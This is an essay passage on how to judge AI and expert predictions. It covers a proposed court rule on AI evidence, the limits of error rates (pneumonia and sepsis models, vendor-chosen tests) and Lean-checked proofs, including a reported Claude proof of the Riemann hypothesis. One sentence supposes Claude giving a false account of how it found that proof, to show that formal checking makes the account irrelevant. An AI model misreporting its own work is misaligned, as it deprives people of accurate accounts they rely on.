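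The committee planned to discuss the revised rule with technical experts and trial lawyers at a symposium in October 2026. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, one purpose of the symposium was to decide whether the rule is necessary. The rule's prospects look poor, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if the committee goes ahead with it, the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

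### Where error rates run out

Counting errors requires knowing the right answers. Nobody can look up how much of the Houston explosion was 3M's fault, and the juries disagreed. A developer could measure how often a model agrees with juries, but that would not show whether the juries were right.

Lenders have a related problem. They can see whether the people they approve repay their loans, but not whether the people they refuse would have. A 95 per cent repayment rate among approved borrowers does not show whether the model was right to refuse the woman with the unfavoured postcode. A lender could test the model's refusals by approving a random sample of the applicants it rejects, but the lender would have to accept the losses on those loans.

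An average score can also hide poor performance on the cases that matter. Suppose the girder model is right about 97 per cent of steel girders and 50 per cent of wrought-iron ones. If 2 per cent of the test girders are wrought iron, the model scores 96 per cent overall, a figure that would badly mislead the owner of a wrought-iron bridge. A stated reason might help if it refers to a property that only steel has, because that would show the model is treating wrought iron as steel.

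A model can also pass its tests and become dangerous once people act on its predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could interpret. A simpler model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the hospital's records because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home might have denied them the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern.

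Here, reading a rule was enough to reveal the danger, which is a good reason to read a model's reasons even when its accuracy is excellent. London could reply that the test measured the wrong thing, and that the hospital should have tested whether patients did better when doctors followed the model's advice. He insists that developers validate a system for the task it will perform. But such a trial would have put patients with asthma at risk.

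Companies often choose the tests for their own products. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, each of which is right 90 per cent of the time, and tests them all on the same 100 cases. If their errors are independent, the best version will probably score about 95 by luck. A customer who sees only that score will expect about half as many errors as the model makes.

Independent tests can give very different results from the seller's. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported a 76 to 83 per cent chance that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. When Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the figure was 63 per cent. The model missed 1,709 of the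 2,552 cases of sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition. Doctors might not have discovered either problem by reading an explanation for every alert.

Some disputes are about values. The county could set its model to flag more girders, which would catch more cracks but cause more false alarms. A validation study can estimate both numbers, but it can't determine how many bridge closures are worth accepting to avoid one collapse. People affected by that choice can reasonably ask for the reasons behind it, which an error rate doesn't provide.

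### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an outsider sometimes doesn't have to rely on the author's honesty or the method's track record. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The software's kernel, which does the final checking, is small enough for specialists to examine closely, and others can write separate checkers to confirm its results.

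Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

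If Claude had given a false account of how it found the proof, the proof would be just as valid. Even a model that produced 99 faulty proofs for every good one would be useful, because the checker would reject the faulty ones. But with the girder model, someone has to go back to the bridge to tell a correct flag from a false alarm.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, since a computer can correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to check which axioms the proof assumes. These tasks are much smaller than reading 17 million lines, but they require someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

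Few expert opinions can be checked in this way. An engineer could write her load calculation in Lean and prove that, under certain assumptions about steel, girders of a given thickness can carry a given lorry. Lean would catch a mistake in the algebra, but it could not check whether she had measured all four girders.
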